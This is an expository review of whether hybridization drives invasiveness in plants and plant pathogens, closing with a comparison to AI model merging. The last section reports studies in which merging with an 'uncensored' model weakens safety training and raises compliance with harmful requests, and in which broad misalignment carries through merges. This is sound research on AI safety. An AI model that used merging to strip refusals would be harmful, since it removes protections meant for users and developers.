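Hybrids thus replaced both subspecies in less than 30 years without becoming more aggressive than the American one. Earlier tests had shown that the Limburg hybrids of 1986 were as harmful as the American subspecies and more harmful than the eastern one. When Brasier and colleagues infected young English elms, the 2008 hybrids caused the trees to lose about 40% of their leaves, much the same as the 1986 hybrids. Selection seems to have favored hybrids with the more aggressive parent's abilities and without the other's weaknesses.

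The hybrids did exceed both parents in one trait, the length of the necks on their spore-producing bodies. Brasier and colleagues suspect that mismatched genes cause this and that it may even be a handicap, since long necks could bend. They also doubt that the fungus will become much more aggressive, because it must still compete in dead bark and reproduce, and improving one ability may weaken another.

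### A hybrid mildew on a hybrid crop

Triticale is a cross between wheat and rye that plant breeders brought to market in the late 1960s. Poland grows 1.3 million hectares of it, about a third of world production, as Dyda, Tyrka and colleagues report in *Genetic mapping of adult-plant resistance genes to powdery mildew in triticale* (2021). At first the crop resisted powdery mildew, a fungus that covers leaves with a white growth. Powdery mildews each infect a narrow range of hosts, and different forms specialize in wheat and rye.

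Around the beginning of this century, mildew became a problem on triticale as well. Troch, Audenaert and colleagues (2012), in *Phylogeography and virulence structure of the powdery mildew population*, compared mildews from triticale, wheat and rye in several parts of Europe, and thought that the wheat form had probably widened its range of hosts. Later work by Menardo and colleagues led to a different explanation. According to *Expecting the unexpected* (2019), the triticale mildew is a new form that arose when wheat mildew crossed with rye mildew. Wheat mildew is a parent in both explanations, but they differ over whether the fungus needed anything from rye mildew.

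Triticale has both wheat and rye genes and may have defences from both, so a fungus with genes from both wheat mildew and rye mildew may be better equipped to overcome them. To test this, researchers would have to identify the rye-mildew genes that help the fungus infect triticale.

*Global genomic analyses of wheat powdery mildew reveal association of pathogen spread* (2022) compares 172 genomes and concludes that wheat mildew hybridized with unknown grass mildews after colonists took it to America. More recently, trade carried American strains to Japan and European strains to China, where they crossed with local ones. Estimates of the wheat yield lost to mildew each year range from 7.6% to 19.9%, but the share due to hybridization is unknown.

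### Ug99 and the exchange of nuclei

Stem rust is a fungus that can destroy a wheat crop. Ug99, a strain that appeared in Uganda in 1998, could infect wheat that relied on *Sr31*, a widely used resistance gene. Its descendants have spread through eastern and southern Africa and as far as Yemen and Iran. *Geographical Correlation and Genetic Diversity of Newly Emerged Races* reports that 90% of known wheat varieties are susceptible.

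Ug99 was too different from older strains to have come from them by mutation. In *Emergence of the Ug99 lineage of the wheat stem rust pathogen*, Li, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2019) traced its origin by sequencing its two nuclei separately. They did the same for an Australian sample of race 21, a strain that had been common in southern Africa since at least the 1920s. One nucleus was almost identical in the two fungi, with about 9,000 single-letter differences. Any other pair of nuclei differed at 876,000 to 1.4 million positions.

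Ordinary mating is very unlikely to have produced the match between Ug99 and the Australian fungus. Before a rust mates, it shuffles the chromosomes of its two nuclei, so each offspring would receive a mixture. Even without any exchange of segments between chromosomes, the chance that all 18 chromosomes in a set would come from the same nucleus is 2 × (1/2)^18, or about one in 131,000. Mating would also normally leave many exchanged segments, about 115 per set in the related flax rust, but Li and colleagues found none. They also confirmed that the matching chromosomes are together in one nucleus of the Australian fungus. An ancestor of Ug99 must therefore have received that nucleus intact.

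The source of the other nucleus is unknown. A sample from Iran has a very similar nucleus, but that sample could be a relative of the donor or a strain that got the nucleus from Ug99. Samples from Pakistan and the Czech Republic also seem to share a nucleus with race 21, so such exchanges may be fairly common. Biologists know little about how these exchanges happen, although they have seen threads of different wheat leaf rusts fuse on contact. *Nuclear exchange generates population diversity in the wheat leaf rust pathogen* (2023) extends the finding of nuclear exchange to wheat leaf rust.

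Exchanging nuclei matters most where rusts can't mate. Stem rust completes its sexual cycle only on barberry, a shrub that governments have removed from many wheat-growing regions to control the disease. Swapping nuclei gives the fungus another way to form new genetic combinations. *From Natural Hosts to Agricultural Threats* (2025) argues from work on wheat stripe rust that the hybrid needs no initial period of adaptation to wheat, because each nucleus comes from a fungus that already lives on it.

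It is less certain that the exchange made Ug99 dangerous. In Li and colleagues' account, hybridization created the lineage by bringing its two nuclei together, and the fungus only later gained the ability to overcome *Sr31*, the trait that made it notorious. An older strain might have undergone a similar change without any exchange.

A later epidemic suggests that a rust can be devastating without being a recent hybrid. In 2013 and 2014, a different strain of stem rust destroyed nearly the whole crop in Ethiopian fields planted with a popular wheat variety. *Population genomics of Puccinia graminis f.sp. tritici highlights the role of admixture* (2022) found no sign of genetic mixing in that strain's group. But the method could have missed mixing between very similar strains, and the group shares most of its ancestry with another group that may have arisen by nuclear exchange.

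### How pathogens differ from plants and animals

A pathogen's host is most of its habitat, so a change in host range can matter more than faster growth or more offspring. A hybrid that infects a plant its parents can't infect also avoids competing with them, much as common cordgrass did on open mud. Scabrum rust in Australia probably arose when wheat stem rust and rye stem rust exchanged nuclei. Both can infect barley, so the exchange could have happened there. *The Ascomycete Verticillium longisporum Is a Hybrid and a Plant Pathogen* describes a fungus of oilseed rape and related plants that has a wider host range than its parents. *Recent co-evolution of two pandemic plant diseases in a multi-hybrid swarm* (2023) traces wheat blast and a disease of ryegrass to a population with several hybrid ancestors. Triticale mildew fits this pattern well, but the alder and elm pathogens stayed on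 their existing hosts.

Many pathogens can also copy a successful combination of genes in vast numbers. Knotweed does this too, but it depends on floods or people to move its fragments, whereas rust spores can travel long distances on the wind. A rust's asexual spores carry both of its nuclei unchanged, so a hybrid rust avoids the breakdown that often follows when hybrid plants and animals reshuffle their genes. Race 21 has persisted this way for about a century.

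Microbes may also be able to combine across larger genetic distances. Hybrids are known from six of the 12 main branches of *Phytophthora*, according to *Phylogeography and population structure of the global, wide host-range hybrid pathogen* (2023). *Unravelling hybridization in Phytophthora using phylogenomics and genome size estimation* (2021) classified all but one of its samples of *P. chlamydospora* as hybrids. Nuclear exchange avoids the problem that makes mules sterile, since the chromosomes of the two nuclei don't have to pair. Li and colleagues studied three stem rust nuclei and found that only 65% to 70% of the genes in each had counterparts in the other two, yet the combinations worked. But a stable pair of nuclei probably needs two different mating types. A fair comparison with plants would also have to include the failed crosses, which leave no disease to investigate.

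### Failed hybrids and missing tests

Some crosses between plant pathogens have produced unfit offspring. The potato blight pathogen, *P. infestans*, formed the natural hybrid *P. andina* with an unknown partner. It also shares a Mexican valley with another close relative, *P. mirabilis*, but when researchers first obtained offspring from those two species, the offspring were mostly unable to infect either parent's hosts. *The Plant Pathogen Phytophthora andina Emerged via Hybridization* reports that some offspring of a later cross did better. Hybrids between the two elm fungi were also unfit, but they still mattered because they passed on genes.

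Other hybrids survive but have not been seen to spread far. In 2004, *Stopping the Rot* described fears that the two mating types of *P. ramorum*, which causes sudden oak death, would cross and produce a worse pathogen. In early laboratory trials, most of the sexual spores died before they matured. *Genomic biosurveillance detects a sexual hybrid in the sudden oak death pathogen* (2022) reported a hybrid from a Canadian nursery, confirming that the cross can happen outside the laboratory. The finding is a reason to destroy infected stock and keep monitoring, but it is not evidence that the hybrid would outcompete its parents in a forest.

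Experiments that compare hybrid pathogens with their parents are rare. Hovick and Whitney found usable experiments for only two hybrid fungi, and these measured only the ability to cause disease. An epidemic's spread also depends on how many spores a pathogen makes, how well it survives between seasons and how far people carry it. Researchers can't responsibly release a new hybrid to measure these things, so they must rely on enclosed trials, places where the hybrid already occurs, and any samples kept from before it arrived.

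## Does hybridization cause invasiveness?

The general argument for the hybridization-invasion hypothesis has four premises: many invaders are hybrids, there are more hybrid invaders than chance would produce, hybrids outperform their parents, and this advantage is why they spread. For most invasive hybrids, including plant pathogens, nobody has measured whether the hybrids do better than their parent species.

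### Many invaders are hybrids

In 2000 Ellstrand and Schierenbeck looked for at least 25 well-documented cases of hybridization preceding invasiveness, and found 28 from 12 plant families. Each case had to meet four criteria. Hybrid ancestry had to be supported by DNA, chromosome counts, partial sterility or other evidence beyond an intermediate appearance. The cross had to be spontaneous, which ruled out artificial hybrids that had escaped from cultivation, including certain mints and poplars. The hybrids had to form a stable new lineage, not a short-lived local mixture. That lineage had to have replaced a parent or colonized a habitat where neither parent grew.

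A plant could meet the last criterion without being much of a pest. The list includes notorious weeds such as common cordgrass, but also a hybrid enchanter's nightshade that is only "sometimes a weed". Nearly all the cases come from the northern temperate zone. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck admitted that this may reflect where evolutionary biologists live.

In 2009 the same two researchers dropped a few cases that were mistaken or based on abstracts and personal communications, but added enough new ones to bring the total to 35. Hovick and Whitney then searched more systematically, reading 1,538 abstracts, and by 2014 had listed 72 hybrids between species that someone had linked to invasiveness, weediness or an expanding range. Fifty-nine were plants, eight were disease-causing fungi or water moulds, and five were animals. They removed one earlier case, a weedy rice called strawhull, because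 new genetic evidence suggested that it wasn't a hybrid between species.

The list grew partly because more people were looking. According to Hovick and colleagues, the number of papers a year on hybridization and invasion rose from nine in 2000 to more than 60 in 2010. The Texas sunflower was on the original list, but its wild plants turned out to have almost no DNA from their supposed second parent. Better DNA evidence may remove more cases. Even so, the evidence for many of the other cases has become stronger since 2000, and many invaders are almost certainly hybrids.

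### Are there more than chance would produce?

The base-rate objection is that hybridization is common, so some invaders would be hybrids even if hybridization had no effect on invasiveness. For example, if people introduced 10,000 plant lineages to new regions, 1,000 of them hybrids, and 3% of lineages became invasive regardless of ancestry, there would be 30 invasive hybrids, slightly more than in the list published in 2000. To answer the objection, researchers need to compare the share of hybrids that become invasive with the share of other lineages that do, and a list of invasive hybrids provides neither figure.

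The original list also resembles a sample of hybrids in general. Of the 28 plants, 24 are herbaceous and 19 are perennial. Ellstrand had earlier examined the ten British genera with the most spontaneous hybrids, and most of those hybrids were also perennial herbs. A long-lived plant has more time to double its chromosomes or spread as a clone, so perennial hybrids are more likely to last. We would expect this resemblance if invasive hybrids were simply the hybrids that persisted, though it doesn't disprove the hypothesis.

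Whitney, Ahern and Campbell tested the hypothesis more broadly in *Hybridization-prone plant families do not generate more invasive species* (2009). If hybridization often creates invaders, families whose species cross readily should contain more invasive species. They found no such pattern across 256 plant families. Whitney later co-wrote the 2014 review, which supports the hypothesis but cites this result as a reason for doubt.

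A comparison of families can easily miss a real effect, because hybrids are a minority in most of them. Suppose 5% of hybrids become invasive, compared with 1% of other species. The overall rate is then 1.08% in a family where 2% of species are hybrids, and 1.4% in one where 10% are. If each family has 200 species, we would expect about 2.2 invaders in the first and 2.8 in the second. Differences in how often gardeners plant each family could completely hide such a small gap.

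Counting hybrids is also difficult. Mitchell, Campbell and colleagues (2019), in *Correlates of hybridization in plants*, a later study that shares all three authors of the 2009 test, measured how readily the species in a genus cross as

100 × hybrids / (*n*(*n* − 1)/2),

where *n* is the number of non-hybrid species and the denominator is the number of possible pairs. A genus of ten species has 45 pairs, so if nine of those pairs have produced hybrids, it scores 20%. The researchers took their counts from eight regional floras (books that list an area's plants) and chose floras that mention many hybrids. They warned that such books may reflect their authors' interest in hybrids as much as the plants themselves. A hybrid counted if it had survived in the wild long enough for a botanist to note it, whether or not it formed a lasting population.

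They also found that groups with more perennials hybridize somewhat more. If perennials and annuals differ in how often they invade, a comparison that ignores lifespan could hide an effect of hybridization or create a false one. So there is no good evidence that hybrids are over-represented among invaders, but the family-level test is too coarse to rule it out.

### Do hybrids outperform their parents?

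Hovick and Whitney's review has the most useful evidence on performance because it included only experiments that grew hybrids and parents under the same conditions and compared the hybrids with the more invasive parent. Suppose a native plant makes 40 seeds, an introduced relative makes 100, and their hybrid makes 80. The hybrid beats the native and the parents' average of 70, but the introduced plant might have invaded faster without the cross.

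Many well-known studies fail this requirement. One found that geese preferred San Francisco Bay's native cordgrass to the hybrid, and presented this as a sign that the hybrid posed a greater risk. But it didn't test smooth cordgrass, the invasive parent, which geese may dislike just as much. In other cases the right comparison is impossible. Some genetic evidence suggests that the invasive form of spotted knapweed arose from a cross with another species, but nobody knows which one.

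Of the 72 hybrids, only 18 had been tested in a suitable experiment, and three of those lacked usable data. The final analysis covered 34 studies of 15 hybrids: 11 plants, two animals and two pathogens. For 34 of the 59 plants on the list, Hovick and Whitney found no data on whether hybridization had made the plant invasive.

To combine results as different as seed counts and plant weights, they used a measure called Hedges' *d*:

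*d* = *J* × (*H* − *P*) / *s*.

*H* and *P* are the average performance of the hybrid and the parent, *s* is the standard deviation (how much individuals vary within the two groups), and *J* is a correction for small samples. If hybrids average 120 seeds, the parent averages 100 and *s* is 40, *d* is 0.5 before the correction. With ten plants in each group, *J* is about 0.96 and *d* falls to 0.48. A positive value means that the hybrid did better. Because *d* also depends on variation, the same difference of 20 seeds would give twice the value if the plants varied half as much.

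Hovick and Whitney separated wild hybrids from resynthesised ones, which researchers made by repeating the cross. In the table, *n* is the number of different hybrids, and *P* is the probability of finding a difference at least this large if there were really none.

| Measure | Wild hybrids | Resynthesised, first generation | Resynthesised, later generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fecundity | Higher (*P* = 0.005, *n* = 6) | No clear difference (*P* = 0.47, *n* = 4) | No clear difference (*P* = 0.47, *n* = 4) |
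| Survival | No clear difference (*P* = 0.72, *n* = 4) | No clear difference (*P* = 0.45, *n* = 3) | No clear difference (*P* = 0.90, *n* = 4) |
| Size | Larger (*P* = 0.046, *n* = 9) | No clear difference (*P* = 0.33, *n* = 2) | No clear difference (*P* = 0.44, *n* = 4) |

Wild hybrids were larger and more fecund than the better parent, but survived no better. Hovick and Whitney called this moderate support for the hypothesis that hybridization causes invasiveness, and noted that the support came almost entirely from plants.

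The fecundity result is based on few cases. The six wild hybrids are California wild radish, the Texas sunflower, Oxford ragwort, a hybrid groundsel and two pathogens. For the pathogens, the researchers measured the ability to cause disease instead of fecundity. The sunflower probably isn't a hybrid. Only the radish and the ragwort had a statistically significant advantage in fecundity when considered individually.

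Cattails and watermilfoils strongly influenced the size result. When Hovick and Whitney divided the wild hybrids by how they reproduce, only those that can spread as clones were significantly larger than their parents, although the difference between clonal and non-clonal hybrids was not significant. Invasive populations of hybrid cattail, watermilfoil and knotweed consist largely of first-generation hybrids. Cloning could have preserved their heterosis from the original cross, so generations of selection aren't needed to explain their size.

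### Why wild hybrids might do better than new ones

Selection is an obvious explanation for invasiveness in hybrids that reproduce sexually, because wild hybrids have had generations to lose their poorer combinations of genes. On this account, hybridization supplies the variation from which selection produces an invasive lineage.

Hovick and Whitney looked for this improvement in resynthesised sunflowers, radishes and lettuces of different generations. For fecundity, *d* rose by about 0.11 per generation, which was not quite statistically significant (*P* = 0.067). According to a curve fitted to the sunflowers and radishes, these hybrids overtook their parents by about the fifth generation, but the lettuces got worse. For survival, which they tracked in sunflowers, lettuces and salamanders, *d* fell by about 0.12 per generation (*P* = 0.011). Plants that put more into seed may have less left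 for survival, so higher fecundity doesn't necessarily mean that the hybrids improved overall.

The contrast between wild and resynthesised hybrids is also weaker than it looks in the table. Only one group had a significant lead, but this doesn't show that the groups differ. When Hovick and Whitney compared them directly, the difference was not significant for fecundity (*P* = 0.19) or size (*P* = 0.28), although there were differences under a less cautious method.

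Survivorship bias could produce the same contrast. Biologists study wild hybrids that have persisted and attracted attention, and these are likely to be unusually good. Suppose the average cross performs as well as its parents, performance follows a bell curve, and biologists notice only the best tenth. The hybrids they notice would average about 1.75 standard deviations above their parents.

The hypothesis could still be true despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on the average hybrid being better. Suppose a lineage becomes invasive only if it performs at least two standard deviations above the average for ordinary lineages. About 2.3% of ordinary lineages would meet that threshold. If hybrids had the same average but varied 1.5 times as much, about 9% of them would meet it, so hybridization would quadruple a lineage's chance of becoming invasive. But if the average hybrid were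 also one standard deviation worse, the share would fall back to 2.3%, the same as for ordinary lineages.

Failed crosses matter as much as successful ones in judging whether hybridization causes invasiveness, but most failures in the wild leave nothing to count. Researchers can solve this problem by recreating the hybrids from their parent species, as long as they record every cross, including those that die, and let the survivors evolve in the field for several generations before comparing them with the parents.

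### Does the advantage cause the spread?

A hybrid that makes more seed won't necessarily spread faster. If seedlings can establish only in a limited number of bare patches, doubling the seed may not produce any more plants. A better measure is the population's growth rate, the factor by which its numbers multiply each year. Only four of the 34 studies reported it, and they covered just two hybrids. In Michigan, hybrid radish populations grew no faster than those of the weedy parent. In lettuce, differences in growth rate came from survival, not seed output.

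The comparison between hybrids and their parents also depends on habitat. In coastal California, hybrids of the succulent *Carpobrotus* grew faster than both parents behind the dunes. They did not do so in the scrub on the bluffs, but that was where they survived grazing best. A researcher working at only one of these sites could reach a misleading conclusion about the hybrids overall.

The most direct test of whether hybridization causes invasiveness would be to start several populations of new hybrids and of each parent in places where none of them already grows, then measure how fast each population increases and spreads. The radish and sunflower field experiments came closest to this.

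Experiments on many plant hybrids also need to control for polyploidy, because 37 of the 59 plant hybrids on the 2014 list are polyploid. Hovick and Whitney proposed crossing plants both between and within the two parent species, then treating half of the offspring with colchicine, a chemical that doubles chromosomes. This would produce hybrids and non-hybrids, each with and without doubled chromosomes. If only the doubled hybrids did well, neither hybridization nor polyploidy alone would explain their success.

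The order of events can also count against a causal claim. Bighead and silver carp, two Asian fishes, had breeding populations in several American states by the early 1990s, but biologists found no hybrids until later that decade. *Resolving the genetic paradox of invasions* nevertheless argues that hybridization helped the carp adapt and reach high densities in the Mississippi basin. It may have, since many of today's fish are later-generation hybrids and early ones could have gone unnoticed. But if the recorded dates are right, hybridization can't explain how the carp became established.

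Hybridization is not necessary for invasion. The comb jelly *Mnemiopsis leidyi*, a jellyfish-like animal from the western Atlantic, hybridizes in its native range. But *Hybridization and adaptive introgression in a marine invasive species in native habitats* reports that nobody has detected hybrids in the places the species has invaded, even with whole-genome data.

A cross with an invader does not necessarily produce a better invader, either. *Phenotypic selection in weedy radish and its bidirectional crop–weed hybrids* notes that some crosses between crops and their wild or weedy relatives appear to have had no effect on weediness or invasiveness. In Australia, occasional crosses between a native and an invasive *Senecio* are unlikely to help the invader, according to Lowe and others (2017), cited in The Molecular Ecologist's *The secret life of invaders* (2018). The original list described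 the hybrid groundsel *Senecio vulgaris* var. *hibernicus* as "rapidly becoming ubiquitous", but Hovick and Whitney singled it out as a case with little experimental support.

These examples are evidence against any general rule that hybridization produces invaders or makes existing ones more invasive. It may still do so occasionally, and common cordgrass remains the clearest case.

### Mixing within species

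Hovick and Whitney left out crosses between populations of the same species, where the evidence has grown quickly. *Genomic investigations of successful invasions* (Kołodziejczyk, Fijarczyk and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 120 genomic papers published between 2015 and 2023. Of the 80 studies that looked for mixing between populations, 61 found it. Invasive populations had also usually kept most of their genetic diversity, which had fallen markedly in 19 studies but had risen, stayed the same or fallen only slightly in 43.

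Mixing is evidently common in successful invasions, but the base-rate problem also applies here. The review covers species that became invasive, so it can't show whether mixing was rarer in introductions that failed. An invader that spreads from several ports will also mix when its populations meet, whether or not mixing helps it. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues regard mixing as an important contributor to success, but they list whether it is a cause or a result of success among the field's main unresolved questions.

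They recommend determining when the mixing happened and growing mixed and unmixed invaders side by side. *Genetic mix could benefit colonising plants and animals* (2014), a summary of a review by Marc Rius and John Darling, also called for tests of whether mixed populations are more likely than unmixed ones to become successful colonists.

Direct comparisons have given inconsistent results. Western corn rootworm, an American beetle that damages maize, reached Europe in separate outbreaks that later met. *No Clear Effect of Admixture between Two European Invading Outbreaks of Diabrotica* found no overall difference between mixed and unmixed beetles in traits related to fitness. In the laboratory, mixing affected how long beetles survived without food, but the effect depended on their sex and where they came from. Researchers also crossed yellow starthistle populations separated by different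 genetic distances. Many crosses produced fitter offspring, but the benefit shrank as the distance grew, and eventually the offspring were less fit, as Ellstrand and Schierenbeck had predicted.

*Dynamic Genetic Changes Reveal* (2025) is especially useful because it compares Palmer amaranth populations in China that failed to establish with others that had established, become invasive or spread further. The weed arrived from both North and South America, probably with imported soybeans. Chloroplast DNA from the South American lineage occurred only in the populations that failed to establish. In nuclear DNA, the South American contribution fell from 34% in established populations to 19% in invasive ones and 3% in those that had spread furthest.

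If mixing between the two lineages had driven the invasion, one would expect the opposite. The researchers suspect that selection removed the South American genes, and in preliminary crosses South American mothers set few seeds with North American pollen. But dilution could also explain much of the decline, since three or four generations of backcrossing to North American plants would reduce 34% to about 3%. The study also compares populations in different places, so it doesn't show how any one population changed over time.

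Work on thale cress, a small Eurasian weed, offers some support for Ellstrand and Schierenbeck's idea that mixing can remove harmful mutations. *Multiple Sources of Introduction of North American Arabidopsis thaliana from across Eurasia* found widespread mixing among the introduced lineages and concluded that it had reduced their burden of these mutations. The evidence comes from DNA, and showing that the mixed plants spread faster as a result would require field trials.

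Two recent meta-analyses cast doubt on the broader idea that genetic diversity as such makes a species invasive. *The General Trends of Genetic Diversity Change in Alien Plants’ Invasion* found slightly but not significantly lower diversity in invasive plant populations than in native ones, and concluded that diversity had no substantial influence on success. *Intraspecific diversity poorly predicts invasibility and invasiveness in communities* (2023) reached a similar conclusion from 37 experimental studies. Genetic mixing could still matter in particular cases, because a population may owe its success to one good combination of genes, regardless of how diverse the rest of its genome is.

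## Model merging: combining the weights of AI models

Model merging combines the weights of two or more trained AI models into one model without training it from scratch. An AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers (often billions) that training sets and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts an existing model, called the base, to a purpose such as mathematics. The developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so other people can download, fine-tune and merge them. Anyone with two suitable models can merge them in minutes, test the result and delete it if it is no good, whereas biologists have to wait for hybrids to grow and seldom see the crosses that fail.

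### How merging works

Suppose two teams fine-tune copies of the same base model, and consider three of its weights. Fine-tuning changes these weights by (+2, 0, +1) in model A and by (0, +2, −1) in model B. Averaging the two models gives a change of (+1, +1, 0) from the base. Changes made in only one model are halved, and the opposite changes to the third weight cancel. Adding both sets of changes to the base, which researchers call task arithmetic, gives a total change of (+2, +2, 0). This keeps the changes made in only one model at full strength, but the changes to the third weight still cancel.

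Both methods are cases of one formula:

merged weights = base + *a* × (changes in A) + *b* × (changes in B).

Averaging sets *a* and *b* to ½, and simple addition sets them to 1. With ten parents, averaging shrinks a change found in only one of them to a tenth of its size. Addition avoids this, but when a weight changed in the same direction in several parents, the total change can be larger than in any one of them.

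*Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (Akiba, Shing and colleagues, 2024) describes two other common methods, which try to resolve conflicts between the changes. TIES discards the smallest changes, picks the dominant direction for each weight and averages only the changes that agree with it. If A had changed the last weight by +3 instead of +1, averaging would give +1 but TIES would give +3. DARE deletes a random share of each model's changes and enlarges the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90% of the changes in each of two models, only about 1% of the weights will carry changes from both.

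### Which models can merge

*MERGE³* (2025) states the usual requirement that all the parents be fine-tuned versions of the same base model. Models with different architectures have no matching weights to average. Even two models with the same architecture usually fail to merge if they started training from different random weights. Their matching internal units end up in different positions, so averaging the weights is like averaging two spreadsheets whose columns are in different orders.

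Researchers can sometimes fix this by reordering one model's units to match the other's. Gilestro (2026) tested reordering on small image classifiers in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*. Averaging two classifiers that had learned the same task from different random starts produced a model with an error rate about four percentage points higher than theirs, and reordering almost eliminated the gap. The averaged model was about 50 points worse when the two classifiers had learned contradictory labels for the same images, and reordering made no difference.

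Another way around the requirement is to stack whole layers from different models instead of mixing their weights. In principle this works across model families, but it often produces models that output nonsense.

The contradictory labels resemble the incompatible genes that cause hybrid breakdown. Gilestro found the same problem in merges of language models that had been taught opposite conventions for ambiguous requests, such as which way to sort a list. On those requests, the merged models scored 2% to 16%, compared with 23% to 25% for their parent models.

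In biology, genetic incompatibilities accumulate as populations diverge, but in Gilestro's experiments divergence alone did no harm. Language models trained on separate skills merged better the longer they trained, with accuracy on those skills rising from 76% to 95%. Across 39 pairs of models, the best predictor of a bad merge was how often the parents gave different answers to the same questions (a correlation of 0.45). The distance between their weights did not detectably predict bad merges. Gilestro also cites studies in which longer training made merging harder, so the result may not hold for other models and methods.

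The comparison with hybrids has other limits. A merged model can have ten parents in any proportions, and one parent can be an ancestor of another. The parents remain available, so developers can retry as often as their testing budget allows. Merging also blends the parents' weights, whereas genes are inherited whole. Gilestro compares plain averaging to the theory of blending inheritance, which Fleeming Jenkin used against Darwin in 1867. If offspring were averages of their parents, each cross would halve a rare useful trait until it disappeared.

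### Merged models that beat their parents

Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, wanted a model that could solve mathematics problems in Japanese. They started with one Japanese model and two English mathematics models, all descended from the same base model. Over 1,000 trials, an evolutionary algorithm generated mixing proportions, tested the resulting models and used the best ones to guide later trials. The table shows scores on 250 separate test questions.

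| Model | Correct answers in Japanese |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| Mathematics parents | 18.4% and 30.0% |
| TIES, standard settings | 4.4% |
| DARE with TIES, standard settings | 35.2% |
| Stacked layers, standard recipe | 0.0% |
| Best fine-tuned parent | 43.2% |
| Evolved merge | 52.0% |
| Evolved merge with evolved layer stacking | 55.2% |

The search explains much of the success, since merging the same parents with standard recipes gave scores from 0% to 35%. The search also used 1,069 practice questions, but fine-tuning the parents on those questions helped less. The merged model was not necessarily better at mathematics than its mathematics parents, because they had poor Japanese and an answer counted only if the number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. Like weedy beet, the merged model combined abilities that its parents had separately.

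Later work made the search more like breeding and reduced the computation it needs. MERGE³ is a version designed for consumer graphics cards. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that another search method, Bayesian optimization, gives competitive results with far fewer tests. *Model Merging* (2026) describes searches for models that do mathematics in Japanese, Romanian, German and Dutch, each with a population of 25 over seven rounds.

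Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, added a form of mate choice. Their algorithm picks one parent for its overall performance, then favours a partner that does well where the first does badly. It also changes the mixing proportions at a random point in the weights, which loosely resembles the way chromosomes swap segments. One merged language model averaged 63.5 across two skills, compared with 37.1 and 47.6 for its parents, but it was worse than each parent at that parent's speciality.

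In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), Dai, Meinardus and colleagues, also at Sakana AI, evolved a population of merged models alongside the tasks used to test them, discarding any offspring that produced gibberish. One evolved model beat the best starting model on a test of general knowledge. A team of eight models, each with 7 billion weights, also covered about 10% more test questions than a single model with 72 billion. This comparison favors the team, because a question counted as covered if any of the eight got it right. One ordinary 7-billion-weight model given eight tries did almost as well as the team.

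The strongest recent results come from Cai, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *FusionEval*. They fine-tuned five copies of Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, to specialize in mathematics, coding, science, following instructions and using software tools. They then merged them in various ways. The table compares the specialist in each field with a merge made by DELLA, a relative of DARE and TIES that tends to drop small changes and keep large ones. The last column shows distillation, which trains another model on guidance from the specialists and took about 13 hours.

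| Test | Specialist | DELLA merge | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 2024 | 74.6 | 75.6 | 67.9 |
| Mathematics, 2025 | 67.9 | 69.4 | 59.8 |
| Coding, version 5 | 47.3 | 59.7 | 45.9 |
| Coding, version 6 | 43.5 | 51.3 | 42.6 |
| Science | 52.9 | 58.2 | 45.5 |
| Instructions, IFEval | 84.6 | 71.9 | 80.3 |
| Instructions, IFBench | 42.0 | 39.2 | 46.1 |
| Tool use | 67.5 | 37.8 | 66.9 |

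The merged model beat the specialists in their own fields on all five tests of reasoning, so it did more than collect their separate abilities. What one specialist learned may also help in another's field. When Cai and colleagues added specialists one at a time to a smaller model, adding the science and coding ones improved its mathematics.

The mathematics lead is too small to mean much, since each test has only 30 questions, but the coding lead of 8 to 12 points is harder to dismiss. Cai and colleagues used quick trials on five of the eight tests to choose each method's settings, which probably helped the merges somewhat. In tool use, the merge kept only about a fifth of the tool specialist's advantage over specialists with no training in it, which scored 28 to 30.

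Merging also seems poor at creating abilities that depend on learning two things together. Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, studied models that answer questions about the internal activity of other models. A model trained on two kinds of question at once could sometimes find a secret word that another model was hiding, although nobody had directly trained it to do so. It succeeded 23.7% of the time. Models trained on only one kind of question succeeded at most 9.5% of the time, and the best merge of two such models reached 12.6%. Most of the weight changes in the jointly trained model were ones that no weighted combination of those two models could produce.

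### Where merging fails

Cai and colleagues did not reproduce their success with Qwen3-8B when they repeated the experiment with Llama-3.2-3B. All six merging methods they tried scored below the specialists on all eight tests. DELLA, again the best on average, kept 57% of the specialists' performance overall and 11% on its worst test. Llama-3.2-3B is smaller than Qwen3-8B and from a different model family, so the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered.

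Larger models do not reliably merge better. Task arithmetic did better on average with the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3 than with the 4-billion-weight version, but slightly worse on its weakest test. Both versions are small by current standards, so it is uncertain how well the best commercial models would merge.

Repeated merging can reduce performance more than a single merge. When Cai and colleagues used DELLA to merge the 4-billion-weight specialists one after another, the merged model kept 78% of the specialists' performance, compared with 88% when they merged them all at once.

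Gilestro followed three lines of language models for six generations, with each line learning a new skill every generation. Lines that never merged reached about 80% accuracy across the six skills. Lines that had to merge with a contemporary every generation fell from 65% to 27%. For lines that could refuse a bad merge, merging gave an early lead, but they finished at 79%, about the same as the lines that never merged.

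### Do unsafe traits pass on?

Developers train most chatbots to refuse harmful requests, and merging can weaken that training. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024), in *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment as well as expertise. (A misaligned model behaves in ways that its developers, or people generally, would not want.)

The effect of merging on safety depends on the parent models. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged several safety-trained models with either a harmless mathematics model or an "uncensored" model, one altered to stop refusing requests. In two models with strong safety training, the uncensored parent raised compliance with harmful requests from about 20% to between 54% and 61%, while the mathematics parent caused no such rise. In a model with weaker safety training, which already complied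 48% of the time, both parents raised compliance. The choice among four merging methods made little difference.

Other unsafe traits fade quickly when only one parent has them. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad advice, such as poor medical advice, can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects too. Zhou and Rodolà merged a model trained on bad medical advice with one trained on bad financial advice, and the result kept 83% to 96% of the broad misalignment. When they merged one of these models in equal parts with a harmless model, about 1% remained, compared with the half that would have remained if the trait had faded in proportion to the mix.

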